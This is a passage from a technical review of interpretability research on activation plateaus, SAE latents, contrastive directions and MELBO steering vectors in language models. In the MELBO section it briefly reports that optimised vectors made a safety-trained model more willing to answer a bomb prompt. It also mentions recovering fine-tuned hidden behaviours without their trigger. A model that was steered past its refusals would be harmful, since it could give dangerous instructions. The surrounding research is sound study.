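At the layer Giglemiani and colleagues studied, a real activation that the SAE reconstructs well has about 21 active latents. The strongest accounts for about 49 percent of the total strength, the next for about 10 percent, and the rest is spread fairly evenly across the others. Active latents also tend to point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with a typical 0.036 for two random directions in GPT-2 small.

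Every method first encodes a real activation with the SAE to get the active latents and their strengths. It then assigns the same strengths to different latents and uses the SAE's decoder to turn the result into a vector.

The random recipe replaces each active latent with one picked at random from the dictionary.

Some latents fire on many tokens and others on very few, and the frequency-matched recipe accounts for this. For each active latent, it picks one of the ten latents with the most similar firing frequency.

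The structured recipe also tries to copy the angles between latents:

1. It takes the strongest latent of the real activation and lists the 100 latents closest to it in firing frequency.
2. From this list, it picks the latent whose cosine similarity with the original strongest latent is closest to 0.42. This is the average cosine similarity between two real activations, measured from the SAE's constant offset b.
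3. For each remaining active latent, it calculates the cosine similarity with the original strongest latent, then finds a replacement that has the same similarity with the new strongest latent.

For example, if a weak latent has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the original strongest latent, its replacement has a similarity of 0.3 with the new strongest latent. Only the strongest latent is matched for frequency, and all the others are chosen by angle alone.

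### Pushing toward synthetic activations

Giglemiani and colleagues first used the synthetic activations as targets. They took 1,000 real activations just before layer 1 and pushed each toward a target in 100 steps of length 0.5. For each push, they recorded the step at which the L2 distance after the final layer rose fastest.

They compared the distributions of these steps using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A KS of 0.45 means that at some step, the share of curves past their steepest point differs by 45 percentage points between the two kinds of target.

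| Target | Mean step of steepest change | Length of push | KS distance from real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Random point with matched mean and covariance | 52.5 | 26.2 | 0.45 |
| Random recipe | 51.3 | 25.7 | 0.39 |
| Frequency-matched recipe | 49.6 | 24.8 | 0.28 |
| Structured recipe | 43.5 | 21.7 | 0.11 |

Real activations are about 40 apart on average, so the output changes fastest about halfway to a real target. The structured recipe comes closest to matching this pattern. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that a bag of latents is not enough to describe real activations and that the geometric relationships between latents matter.

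However, the recipes also produce targets at different distances. A push of fixed length covers a smaller share of the path to a distant target, so the steepest change tends to come later. In an appendix, Giglemiani and colleagues therefore divided each path into 100 equal parts, regardless of its length. Dividing the average push length in the table above by the average share of the path gives a rough estimate of the distance to each type of target.

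| Target | Share of path at steepest change | KS distance from real | Estimated distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 52% | 0 | 40 |
| Random point with matched mean and covariance | 65% | 0.62 | 40 |
| Random recipe | 55% | 0.19 | 46 |
| Frequency-matched recipe | 57% | 0.27 | 43 |
| Structured recipe | 56% | 0.22 | 39 |

The structured recipe loses most of its advantage in this setup. Giglemiani and colleagues write that both matched recipes outperform the random one here, but the random recipe is slightly ahead in their results. The order of the three probably means little, since the frequency-matched recipe scored 0.28 in one run of the fixed-step test and 0.31 in another.

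The structured recipe did well with fixed steps largely because its targets were at the right distance. Its 0.42 condition makes the new strongest latent point partly the same way as the old one, which brings the target closer to the starting point. A variant dropped this condition and chose the strongest latent by frequency alone. With fixed steps, its KS distance from real activations rose from 0.11 to 0.31. With relative steps, the KS distance fell from 0.22 to 0.17, the best score of any recipe.

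All the recipes produce activations that resemble real ones much more closely than random points do, even though the random points are at the right distance. The recipes share the same list of strengths, in which one latent dominates the rest. A push toward such a target concentrates much of the change in one direction, which fits the idea that concentrated changes take effect sooner. But that direction may not have to be a feature. Giglemiani and colleagues could have tested this by running the recipes with a dictionary of random directions, but they did not.

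There is still some evidence that angles matter. Giglemiani and colleagues also compared where each curve first departed from its initial straight line. With relative steps, the KS distance was 0.17 for the structured recipe, 0.27 for random points, and 0.37 for the frequency-matched recipe, which therefore did worse than random points. They suspect that the curves for frequency-matched targets start with a steeper slope, which has to change more before it counts as a departure.

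All these perturbations also move the starting activation along its difference from a target, so they have the baseline problem that Lee and Heimersheim identified. This problem makes the gap between real and random targets hard to interpret, and these methods are judged against that gap.

### Starting from synthetic activations

A test of plateaus has to start from the synthetic activations themselves. Giglemiani and colleagues therefore compared frequency-matched and structured starting points with real and random ones, using the same threshold of 20 for the L2 distance.

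Real activations withstood clearly larger perturbations than any other type. Structured activations withstood about as much as random points, and frequency-matched ones withstood the least. The structured recipe therefore produces activations that work well as points to perturb toward but poorly as points to start from.

These two results are compatible. A push toward a synthetic activation starts from a real one and first has to cross the real activation's plateau, so the position of the jump depends heavily on the starting point, and the target may not need a plateau of its own. If the push starts from the synthetic activation instead, any plateau at the start must be the synthetic activation's own.

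The threshold of 20 measures the size of the response but not the shape of the curve. If the output distance were always twice the length of the push for one activation and equal to it for another, it would pass 20 at a length of 10 for the first and 20 for the second. The second activation would score twice as high, although neither has a plateau. The test shows most directly that GPT-2 is more sensitive around these synthetic activations than around real ones.

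The SAE's decoder errors do not by themselves destroy the plateau. Giglemiani and colleagues encoded real activations and decoded them again without swapping any latents. As targets, these reconstructions were almost indistinguishable from the originals, with a KS distance of 0.02 using fixed steps and 0.11 using relative steps. As starting points, they had plateaus. A sum of SAE latents can therefore lie on a plateau if it contains the latents and strengths that the encoder chose, but the plateau disappears when other latents replace them.

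The success of the reconstructions is weak evidence that the latents are features, because a reconstruction lies very close to the original activation. This SAE captures about 98 percent of the variance at this layer. If two real activations are typically 40 apart, the variance is about 40²/2, or 800, and the missing 2 percent corresponds to an error of length

√(0.02 × 800) = 4

Real activations stay on their plateaus even when moved much farther than 4 in a random direction. So almost any point at distance 4 from a real activation should still be on its plateau, even if the dictionary had nothing to do with the model's features.

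Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus around real activations with a couple of SAE features added or removed, which falls between these two cases. The recipes are a much harsher test because they replace all of the about 21 latents at once. Swapping one latent, then two, then five would show whether the plateau shrinks gradually or disappears as soon as the strongest latent changes.

These results all come from a single SAE at an early layer of one small model. That early, the dominant latent may mostly identify the last token. Latents deeper in the model might combine more freely. Finlayson and colleagues later compared real and synthetic activations in larger models, but they didn't build any of the synthetic ones from SAE latents.

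### Why the substitutes have no plateau

One explanation is that the assembled activations combine latents that never occur together. Giglemiani and colleagues left co-occurrence for future work. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured it in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B by comparing how often two latents fire on the same token with how often they would if independent. Most latents were largely independent, but a small fraction formed clusters that fired together more often than expected. In one Gemma cluster, a latent for "some of" and a latent for "all of" were both active on phrases such as "many of", and their relative strengths tracked the quantity.

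These clusters became smaller and rarer in larger SAEs. Giglemiani and colleagues used a fairly large SAE, with about 25,000 latents, so missing clusters alone seem unlikely to explain why synthetic activations generally lack plateaus. But Clarke and colleagues also found many pairs of latents that fired together much less often than expected, and a synthetic activation can easily include such a pair. A set of 21 latents contains 210 pairs. If one pair in a hundred were incompatible, independently of the others, about 88 percent of random sets would contain at least one.

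The structured recipe doesn't solve this problem, because it controls the angle between the strongest latent and each of the other 20, but not the 190 angles among those 20. In real activations, the weaker latents have an average similarity of 0.18 with the strongest latent and about 0.3 with each other. If two replacements each have a similarity of 0.18 with the strongest latent but are otherwise unrelated, their similarity with each other is only 0.18², or about 0.03. Giglemiani and colleagues confirm that their synthetic activations don't closely match the real distribution of angles.

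The strengths assigned to the replacement latents may also be unrealistic. If two real activations are 40 apart, have a cosine similarity of 0.42 and are equally far from the SAE's offset, each is about 37 from it. The strengths of the active latents must then add up to at least 37, because a sum of vectors can't be longer than the sum of their lengths. That gives the strongest latent a strength of at least 18, while many of the others may be around 1. A replacement that fires as often as the strongest latent may never reach 18 on real text. Choosing replacements that normally reach the assigned strength would be an easy improvement.

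More fundamentally, the latents may not be the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained four types of SAE on synthetic data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they explained about 71 percent of the variance. On real activations, SAEs with partly random directions or activation patterns scored almost as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and about equally well on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

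A dictionary like that could produce the pattern in GPT-2. Suppose each latent mixes several true features, and the encoder picks latents whose unwanted parts cancel. The reconstruction would be accurate, but after a swap the unwanted parts would no longer cancel, leaving many features weakly active. Rare latents may be especially unreliable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, about 35 percent of a Pythia-160M SAE's latents had no match in any of eight others trained from different random starting weights. The latents that activated least often generally had no match.

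It is also possible that the latents describe something real but can't be changed independently, because activations lie on curved surfaces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such surfaces in Llama-3.1-8B for concepts including days, colours and temperatures. They argue that SAEs often cover a curved surface with many latents, each active in its own small region. Editing a single latent then pushes the activation off the surface.

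Suppose a concept occupies a circle of radius 1, covered by twelve latents that point like the hours on a clock. A position halfway between 12 and 1 o'clock is the sum of those two latents at a strength of 0.52 each. If a recipe swaps the 1 o'clock latent for the 3 o'clock one and keeps the strengths, the sum has a length of only 0.73, well inside the circle. If it swaps in the 6 o'clock latent instead, the two latents cancel completely. All twelve latents are correct, and each may fire equally often, but at these strengths only neighbouring ones combine into a valid position.

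This explanation overlaps with the co-occurrence explanation, since neighbouring tiles fire together and distant ones exclude each other. Bhalla and colleagues used these patterns to find groups of latents that cover the same surface, and report that similarity between the latents' directions isn't always enough to identify the groups. This could be another reason matching cosine similarities didn't restore the plateaus. Curved surfaces also fit Chan's account of plateaus as general robustness.

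Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, offer some evidence that SAE directions lead away from real activations. They trained a diffusion model, a network that gradually turns noise into realistic samples, on a billion activations from a Llama model. They then added SAE directions to activations in Llama-3.1-8B to steer its text toward a concept. Strong steering made the text less fluent. Adding some noise to the steered activation and letting the diffusion model remove it made the text more fluent at the same strength of the concept, on average over 500 SAE directions.

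Luo and colleagues also found that their generated activations matched the real distribution better than SAE reconstructions did, with a Fréchet distance of 5.9 against 6.9 in the 8B model. But this measure compares only means and covariances, so the random points in the GPT-2 experiments would score well on it even though they have no plateaus.

A diffusion model trained on GPT-2's activations could help distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could use it to correct the structured synthetic activations slightly, then repeat the plateau test. If the plateaus returned while most of the substituted latents stayed active, the latents would be usable, and the recipes would have failed because they combined latents in ways that real text does not.

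## Directions found by contrast or by optimising their effect

The experiments with SAE latents had no likely feature as a positive control. Researchers can find candidates without a dictionary either by searching for the directions that change later activations the most or by comparing prompts that differ in a single concept. In experiments from 2026, directions found by comparing prompts ended plateaus clearly earlier than realistic random directions did. This is good evidence that the model is sensitive to these directions, but much weaker evidence that they are features.

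### Searching for a large effect

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a search method known by the title's initials, MELBO. It adds a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer and adjusts θ by gradient ascent to maximise

Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R

Here Zᵢₜ(θ) is the activation at a later layer for prompt i and token t, and Zᵢₜ(0) is the same activation without the added vector. The objective does not describe the behaviour that the search should find.

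The exponent p controls how the effect spreads over tokens. When p is 2, a change of 1 at each of four tokens counts as much as a change of 2 at one token. When p is 4, the concentrated change counts four times as much. The exponent q matters only with several prompts, because with one prompt it doesn't affect which θ is best.

The search has to keep the length R fixed, because otherwise it could increase the effect just by making θ longer. Mack expected that a short vector might do nothing and a long one might produce gibberish, but in most of his examples some length in between gave fluent text that differed from the model's usual answer. Random vectors of the same length mostly just reworded that answer, if they changed it at all.

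The objective has many local maxima, so searches from different random starting points can end at different vectors. Requiring each new vector to be at right angles to the others helped Mack find varied behaviours in larger models.

MELBO is closely related to the measurement of plateaus. If the response always grows with the length of the push, and one direction has the largest response, T, of all directions at length R, then no other direction reaches T at a shorter length. A perfect search would therefore find the direction with the shortest plateau for the threshold T. Heimersheim and Mendel cited MELBO as a model for how one might find features as peaks of sensitivity. But MELBO vectors are chosen for their sensitivity, so the evidence that they are features has to come from the behaviour they cause, not from their short plateaus.

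### What the optimised vectors did

Mack trained 32 vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, a model with safety training, using the single prompt "How can I make a bomb?" Most of the vectors only made the model reword its refusal, but two made it answer as if the question were about a game, either Minecraft or Dungeons & Dragons. Two others made it more willing to give real instructions.

These effects carried over to other prompts. With the Minecraft vector, the model gave advice for the game when asked about taming a cat. Subtracting one of the vectors that had overcome the refusal made the model refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to tie one's shoes.

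In the much smaller Qwen-1.8B, a vector trained on one arithmetic problem made the model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11 to 63 percent. Mack also fine-tuned hidden behaviours into this model and recovered them by training vectors on a prompt without the trigger, although he failed to detect subtler ones. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a week-long replication, trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the bomb prompt and also found several with a recognisable meaning.

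Mack and Turner conclude that directions with an unusually large effect for their length must be important, because later layers evidently use them. The hidden behaviours support this, since Mack knew they were in the model before he searched for them. But Mack optimised all 32 vectors for their effect on later activations, and most had no interesting effect on the text. So a direction can have a large effect inside the model without having a recognisable meaning.

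The search may not need the non-linear behaviour that produces plateaus. For a very short θ, the change at the later layer is approximately Jθ, where J is the Jacobian from the early layer to the later one. With p = 2 and q = 1, the objective becomes ‖Jθ‖², and the best direction is the top singular vector of J, the direction that J stretches the most. Mack tried an equivalent shortcut on Qwen-1.8B and found nothing interesting. But *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* (2026) reports a singular-vector method that steered models almost as well as MELBO, and both steered more strongly than the usual method of adding a contrastive direction.

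The success of singular vectors suggests that later layers only dampen small errors, as in GPT-2, and dampen them less in some directions than in others. If the layers erased small errors completely, as the rounding layer of Hänni and colleagues does, J would be zero around a real activation and would have no meaningful singular vectors.

### Contrastive directions

A contrastive direction doesn't have this circularity, because researchers construct it without looking at its effect. They run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one concept and subtract the mean activations:

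d = mean of a(s⁺) − mean of a(s⁻)

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are prompts from the two sets, and a(s) is the activation for prompt s. Averaging removes much of what is specific to individual prompts. Suppose the two activations in each matched pair differ by a shared part plus an equally long, unrelated part specific to that pair. The difference from a single pair then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the shared part, and the average over 30 pairs has 0.98.

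In *Finding features in transformers* (20 March 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested such directions using three pairs of classes: English and Mandarin text, Python and Haskell code, and male and female wording. Each class had 30 prompts, matched in meaning with those of the other class in its pair. For example, "The sun rises in the" appeared in both English and Mandarin. They then took ten new prompts from one class and rotated their last-token activations toward the other class, keeping the activations' length fixed.

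Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They made the change at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and at layer 7 in Qwen, the earliest layers for which they had SAEs, and measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer.

For comparison, they also rotated each activation toward ten of its most active SAE latents. Each random direction was the difference between the activations of two random prompts from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, which is a stricter baseline than isotropic noise.

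The contrastive directions broke the plateau at much smaller angles than the SAE or random directions, and the SAE directions mostly behaved like the random ones. The published curves show this for all three concepts in Gemma, and for English to Mandarin in Llama and Qwen. The SAE results were much the same whether the latents were the most active ones, random entries from the dictionary, or latents active on the opposite class, such as Mandarin latents applied to English text.

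Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the English–Mandarin test in Gemma with several changes. They added vectors in a straight line instead of rotating, replaced the L2 distance with KL divergence or cosine distance, and moved the perturbation from layer 2 to layer 8. The plateaus were weaker at layer 8, as expected with fewer layers left, but the contrastive direction still stood out every time.

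A reader asked whether the model actually starts writing Chinese. Ferreira da Silva replied that in Qwen3 the share of Mandarin tokens in the output peaks at about 80 percent, at a rotation of about 20 degrees. This rotation moves the activation by only 35 percent of its length. The Mandarin share peaks at roughly the same angle as the internal response, and the text begins to change at about the angle where that response begins to rise. So in this example, the end of the plateau marks a real change in behaviour. He added that how well steering works depends somewhat on the input and the concept.

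### Is the comparison fair?

Even the random directions in this test may be too weak a baseline. The test moves an English activation along the mean for Mandarin minus the mean for English, which removes what English activations have in common and adds what Mandarin ones have in common. A random direction, the difference between two random web texts, doesn't specifically remove anything from the starting activation. The contrastive direction may therefore have part of the advantage that Lee and Heimersheim found for directions that subtract the original activation.

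Starting from prompts that belong to neither class reduces this problem. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did so in their June paper, with 30 ordinary five-token web prompts in Gemma-2-9B. At every angle, the directions for wealth and gender had a larger effect than the random baseline for at least 19 of the 30 prompts (63 percent), and the median difference was clearly positive. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on starting from the opposite class, but it is far from universal, and the baseline was isotropic noise.

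The height of the response curve matters too. Suppose two directions both lead to a boundary at 40 degrees, and both curves follow

response = H / (1 + e^(−(θ − 40)/5))

with θ in degrees and H as the final height. If H is 200 for one direction and 50 for the other, they cross a threshold of 40 at about 33 and 47 degrees. The first direction appears to have a much shorter plateau, although both boundaries are in the same place. A switch from English to Mandarin probably changes late activations more than most random perturbations do, so it might have this advantage. Dividing each curve by its final height would remove it.

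Three concepts are also a small sample, and two of them are unusually easy to detect. A Mandarin prompt normally ends in a Chinese character, and the activation in an early layer still depends heavily on the last token. The English–Mandarin direction may therefore mostly encode a difference in script. Python and Haskell could have a similar problem if their prompts tend to end in different symbols. Gender is a better test. The June paper's gender pairs include "He ran home" and "She ran home", which end in the same word, so any difference at the last token must have come through attention. If the March prompts were similar, last-token identity can't explain why the gender direction also acts early.

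### What the SAE result means

The result for SAE directions seems to conflict with the 2024 experiments, in which these directions always had more effect than isotropic noise, but the two sets of experiments used different baselines.

| | Lee and Heimersheim, 2024 | *Finding features in transformers*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen 3-1.7B |
| Perturbation | Added vector, all tokens | Rotation, last token |
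| Main SAE latents | Inactive in the passage | Most active on the input |
| Baseline | Isotropic noise and mixtures with realistic covariance | Differences between two real activations |
| Effect of SAE directions | Always above isotropic noise, above or below the mixtures depending on the SAE | Mostly similar to the baseline |

The 2026 baseline is what Lee and Heimersheim called a real mixture. The findings don't contradict each other, since SAE directions in the larger models might also beat isotropic noise, but they agree only approximately because some SAEs with a low L0 beat the mixtures in GPT-2.

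Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim treat their result as evidence that SAEs don't find the features the model computes with. That conclusion is reasonable for the latents they tested, but the choice of latents and layer limits how far it extends. The latents most active on an English prompt may have little to do with English. Some may only identify the last token, and strengthening a feature that is already present may do little. The latents most active on Mandarin text match the contrastive direction more closely, but they could include many that are active on any text.

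A stricter test would use the latent that best separates the English prompts from the Mandarin ones, or the one closest to the contrastive direction. If even that latent behaved like a random direction, that would be a serious problem for the SAE. At layer 2 there may be no latent for the language, because the model may not yet have combined its evidence about the language into one feature. The check at layer 8 makes this less of a concern for Gemma.

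A feature can also fail the test because of where the researchers measure the response. The March experiments perturb the last token and measure the response at the end of the same prompt, so they would miss a feature that matters only when later tokens attend to it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found that the most active latents of a Gemma SAE have more effect than mixtures of them, so directions that look ordinary in sensitivity tests alone can still have a special role in the model.

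### Sensitive directions that need not be features

A direction can also act early without being a feature. Even a network with no learned concepts has some directions that affect its output more than others. Take a stack of L large square matrices with random entries, scaled so that a typical vector keeps its length. The most sensitive direction grows by a factor of about

√( (L + 1)^(L + 1) / L^L )

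which is 2 for one matrix and 5.3 for ten. In the ten-layer network, a push along this direction reaches any threshold at less than a fifth of the usual length, although the network is linear and hasn't learned anything.

Language models may contain similar directions. In the Pythia models that Fahradyan and colleagues studied, a few very large activation components strongly influenced the output. A perturbation toward these components might end a plateau early without representing a concept.

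Nor does an interpretable effect on the text settle the matter. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) describes a search that started from a MELBO vector that made a model write code. It then found hundreds of other vectors with similar effects, all at right angles to each other. If f is a unit vector for a single "write code" feature and v₁, v₂ and so on are the steering vectors scaled to length 1, then

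Σᵢ (vᵢ · f)² ≤ 1

At most four of the vectors can have a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more with f, and across 800 of them the root-mean-square similarity is at most 0.035. Nearly all of them must therefore work by some means other than pointing along f. It seems more likely that many different perturbations can lead to the same behaviour than that the model has hundreds of separate features related to code. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim likewise caution that interpretable steering doesn't establish that a direction is a feature. In their June paper, a rotation toward poverty made Gemma write about a man with no money for food, but they count this only as support for their experimental setup.

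Contrastive directions are less open to this objection than MELBO vectors, since nobody chose them for their effect. They act early, which shows that differences between real classes of text tend to lie along directions the model is sensitive to. However, such a difference could easily combine several features. Moving from English to Mandarin changes the script, vocabulary and grammar, and the model may represent each separately. According to the error-correction theory, a single feature should then act even earlier than the contrastive direction.

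Heimersheim hopes to find features without starting from human concepts, because methods that need such concepts would probably fail on a model that has developed its own. Contrastive directions need labelled prompts, so they are more useful for checking a test than for discovering unknown features. An unsupervised search could look for local peaks of sensitivity, but features aren't such peaks in every network.

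Suppose two features, A and B, are at right angles, and a push along either one moves the output in the same direction by 1 per unit of length. If the network adds their effects, a push along (A + B)/√2 moves the output by 1.41 per unit, so a search for the most sensitive direction would find the mixture and miss both features. If instead neither feature has any effect until its strength reaches 0.5, a push along A takes effect at length 0.5 and a push along the mixture at length 0.71, so single features are the most sensitive directions. Comparing each contrastive direction with its mixtures can distinguish these two kinds of network, but measuring the directions one at a time can't.

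## Are single directions privileged over mixtures of them?

The network that adds the effects of A and B is more sensitive to an even mixture than to either feature alone, while the network with separate thresholds is less sensitive to the mixture. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim made this comparison in six language models. They typically had to push about 5 percent further along an even mixture of two contrastive directions than along a single one, while mixtures of random directions needed almost no extra push. This is fairly good evidence that the models treat contrastive directions specially, but it doesn't show that each one is a single feature.

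Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a prediction of Hänni and colleagues' theory, that later layers suppress perturbations in most directions but let them through along feature directions. They call this feature-specific error correction.

### From two directions to a superellipse

They model the response to a perturbation v as

R(v) = F(Σᵢ wᵢ · |fᵢ · v|ᵖ)

where fᵢ is the unit direction of feature i, wᵢ is the model's sensitivity to it, and F is some increasing function. The exponent p determines how the components of a perturbation combine. With p = 1 their effects add up, as in the first network above. As p grows, the largest component matters more and more, and in the limit only that component counts, as in the network with separate thresholds.

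To estimate p, they take two candidate directions, remove any part along the activation x, and make them perpendicular to each other. The results, d₁ and d₂, give a mixture for every mixing angle φ:

d(φ) = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

They then rotate x toward the mixture by an angle θ. The activation changes by

(cos θ − 1) · x + sin θ · ‖x‖ · d(φ)

The first part is perpendicular to both directions, so only the second part has a component along either of them. If all other features contribute negligibly, the plateau ends when

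w₁ · (‖x‖ sin θ cos φ)ᵖ + w₂ · (‖x‖ sin θ sin φ)ᵖ = c

for some fixed level c. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the two directions on their own. Then w₁ · (‖x‖ sin θ₁)ᵖ and w₂ · (‖x‖ sin θ₂)ᵖ also equal c, and dividing by c gives

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

The equation no longer contains the weights, the length of x or the function F, so p is the only unknown. Its graph, with the two rescaled components as axes, is a superellipse. The curve is a diamond for p = 1 and a circle for p = 2, and it approaches a square as p grows. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measure the plateau-breaking angle for many mixtures and choose the p that fits best.

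If both directions end the plateau at the same angle, the equation gives for the even mixture

sin θ / sin θ₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

| Exponent p | Push needed along the even mixture | Plateau-breaking angle of the mixture if each direction alone breaks at 40° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 times as far | 27° |
| 2 | Equally far | 40° |
| 2.3 | 1.05 times as far | 42° |
| 3 | 1.12 times as far | 46° |
| Limit of large p | 1.41 times as far | 65° |

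The test therefore has to detect differences of a few degrees.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim define the end of the plateau as the point where the response crosses a threshold. They first used one threshold for all directions, but the least sensitive directions never reached it and the most sensitive ones crossed it almost immediately. They now set it separately for each pair of directions, as a fraction of the smaller of the two maximum responses, so that both directions are certain to cross it.

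### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

With p = 2, the response depends on the quadratic form vᵀAv, where A = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ. In a d-dimensional space, A is a d × d symmetric matrix no matter how many features contribute to it. It has at most d perpendicular axes with non-zero sensitivity, so it can't single out thousands of additional directions.

Sensitivity can fail to single out individual features even when there are only two. If they are perpendicular and equally strong, the model is as sensitive to every mixture of them as to either feature alone. If their weights are 4 and 1, the weaker feature isn't a local peak of sensitivity. A unit push along it scores 1, but tilting the push 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) toward the stronger feature raises the score to 1.03.

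With p = 3, the same tilt lowers the score to 0.99. The push contains slightly less of the weaker feature, and its small component along the stronger one, once cubed, is too small to compensate. For any p above 2, each of the two features is a local peak, however weak it is. But a weak feature can be less sensitive than a mixture. The even mixture of these two features scores 1.77 with p = 3.

The earlier example, with 20,000 equally important features in random directions of a 768-dimensional space, shows how p matters under superposition. Every push has a small component along every feature, so the table gives the total score across all features for a push of length 1.

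| Exponent p | Score of a random direction | Score of a single feature | How much further a random push has to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 27 | 2% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 81% |

With p = 2, a feature barely differs from a random direction, and the most sensitive direction is a mixture with a score of about 37. In the limit of large p, a push in a random direction has to be about seven times as long as a push along one feature.

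This example also casts doubt on the assumption that other features contribute negligibly, because with p = 3 a push along a single feature scores 2.5, and 1.5 of that comes from other features. An even mixture of two features scores 0.71 from those two and 1.5 from the rest, so it needs a push only 4 percent longer than a single feature does. The superellipse fit would then give an exponent of about 2.3 instead of 3, and it would still look good, since the two curves differ by at most about 0.2 percent. So a measured exponent of 2.3 could come from a considerably higher true exponent, although the size of this effect depends on how many features the model has and how much they overlap.

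### Exponents for six kinds of direction

The main experiment perturbs Gemma-2-9B at layer 2 and measures the L2 distance at layer 40, using the last token of ordinary five-token web prompts. The contrastive set has 33 directions: 14 for concepts such as tense, sentiment, honesty and refusal; 10 from English to another natural language; and 9 from English to a programming language.

Of the 528 possible pairs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the 318 with a cosine similarity below 0.1. Making two strongly overlapping directions perpendicular would change at least one of them so much that it no longer represented its concept.

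The SAE set contains the 33 latents, out of about 16,000 in the dictionary, that were most active across 10,000 web prompts. The MELBO directions come from a search for large downstream effects.

There are three controls. Random directions are not biased towards any part of the space. PCA directions are the top principal components of activations on the same 10,000 prompts. Random-difference directions, like the contrastive ones, are averages of differences between activations, but the prompts are paired at random and have no concept in common.

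| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Median | Extra push for an even mixture at the mean exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |

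The evidence is strongest for the contrastive directions, whose interval is well above those of all the controls. The SAE interval starts just above where the PCA interval ends. The MELBO interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps with all three controls, so the case for the MELBO directions is weak. The intervals come from resampling whole directions rather than pairs, which is the right choice because hundreds of pairs built from 33 directions are far from independent.

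A single pair is weak evidence, because with p = 2.3 the boundary is on average only about 2.5 percent further out than a circle, and in some settings the measured points typically lie as much as 2 percent from the fitted curve. The result is convincing only because the same procedure gives values of p close to 2 for hundreds of control pairs.

High variance alone doesn't produce the effect, since the top principal components have an exponent of about 2. This PCA control is particularly useful because an SAE might favour the directions in which activations vary most, which could make its latents look important only because of their variance.

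### Rotating the directions and changing the setup

If the exponent depends on the contrastive directions themselves, it should fall as we move away from them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this on 40 pairs by tilting each direction step by step toward its own random target. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. The prompts, layer and fitting method stayed the same throughout, so they don't explain the high values.

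They also repeated the contrastive measurement with many changes to the setup:

- adding vectors in a straight line instead of rotating
- perturbing at layers 5, 10 and 20, or at other token positions
- measuring at layers 30 and 35
- using cosine distance or KL divergence
- halving and doubling the threshold
- starting from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia or computer code
- using Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B or Yi-1.5-9B instead of Gemma

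The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63, and the median between 2.11 and 2.50, so the contrastive result is unlikely to depend on one model or measure. The SAE result lacks this support because all the latents tested came from one dictionary at one layer of Gemma.

### A small network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried the test on a network whose features are known. The network performs a denoising task that Vaintrob (2026) proposed in *A tale of three theories* for studying superposition. The input is a list of zeros with two or three ones, plus random noise, and the network has to return the clean list. Each position in the list is a feature. The hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are features, so the features must share neurons and perfect reconstruction is impossible.

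Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's version has 1,024 neurons and 4,096 to 16,384 features, two of them active at a time. It computes

y = c_out · Eᵀ · tanh³(c_in · E · x)

where the entries of E are random, mostly 0 and otherwise 1 or −1. They did not train E. They chose only how many entries are non-zero and the two scaling factors, c_in and c_out. The loss counts errors on active features hundreds of times more heavily than errors on inactive ones, because otherwise the network could do well by always returning zeros.

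The random matrix is reasonably similar to a trained one. In the networks that Vaintrob trained, the encoder weights formed three clusters, centered at roughly −1.5, 0 and 1.5. With superposition, the weights within each cluster were scattered almost at random.

Mixtures have less effect because tanh³ is nearly flat around zero. In the version with 8,192 features, each feature feeds about 102 neurons, and two features share only about ten of them. An even mixture therefore reaches almost twice as many neurons as a single feature, but each receives only 71 percent as strong a signal. For small inputs, tanh³ is close to a cube, so each neuron's output is only about 35 percent as large. The change in the hidden layer is about half as long as for a single feature. With linear neurons, the weaker signals and the larger number of neurons would cancel, giving p = 2.

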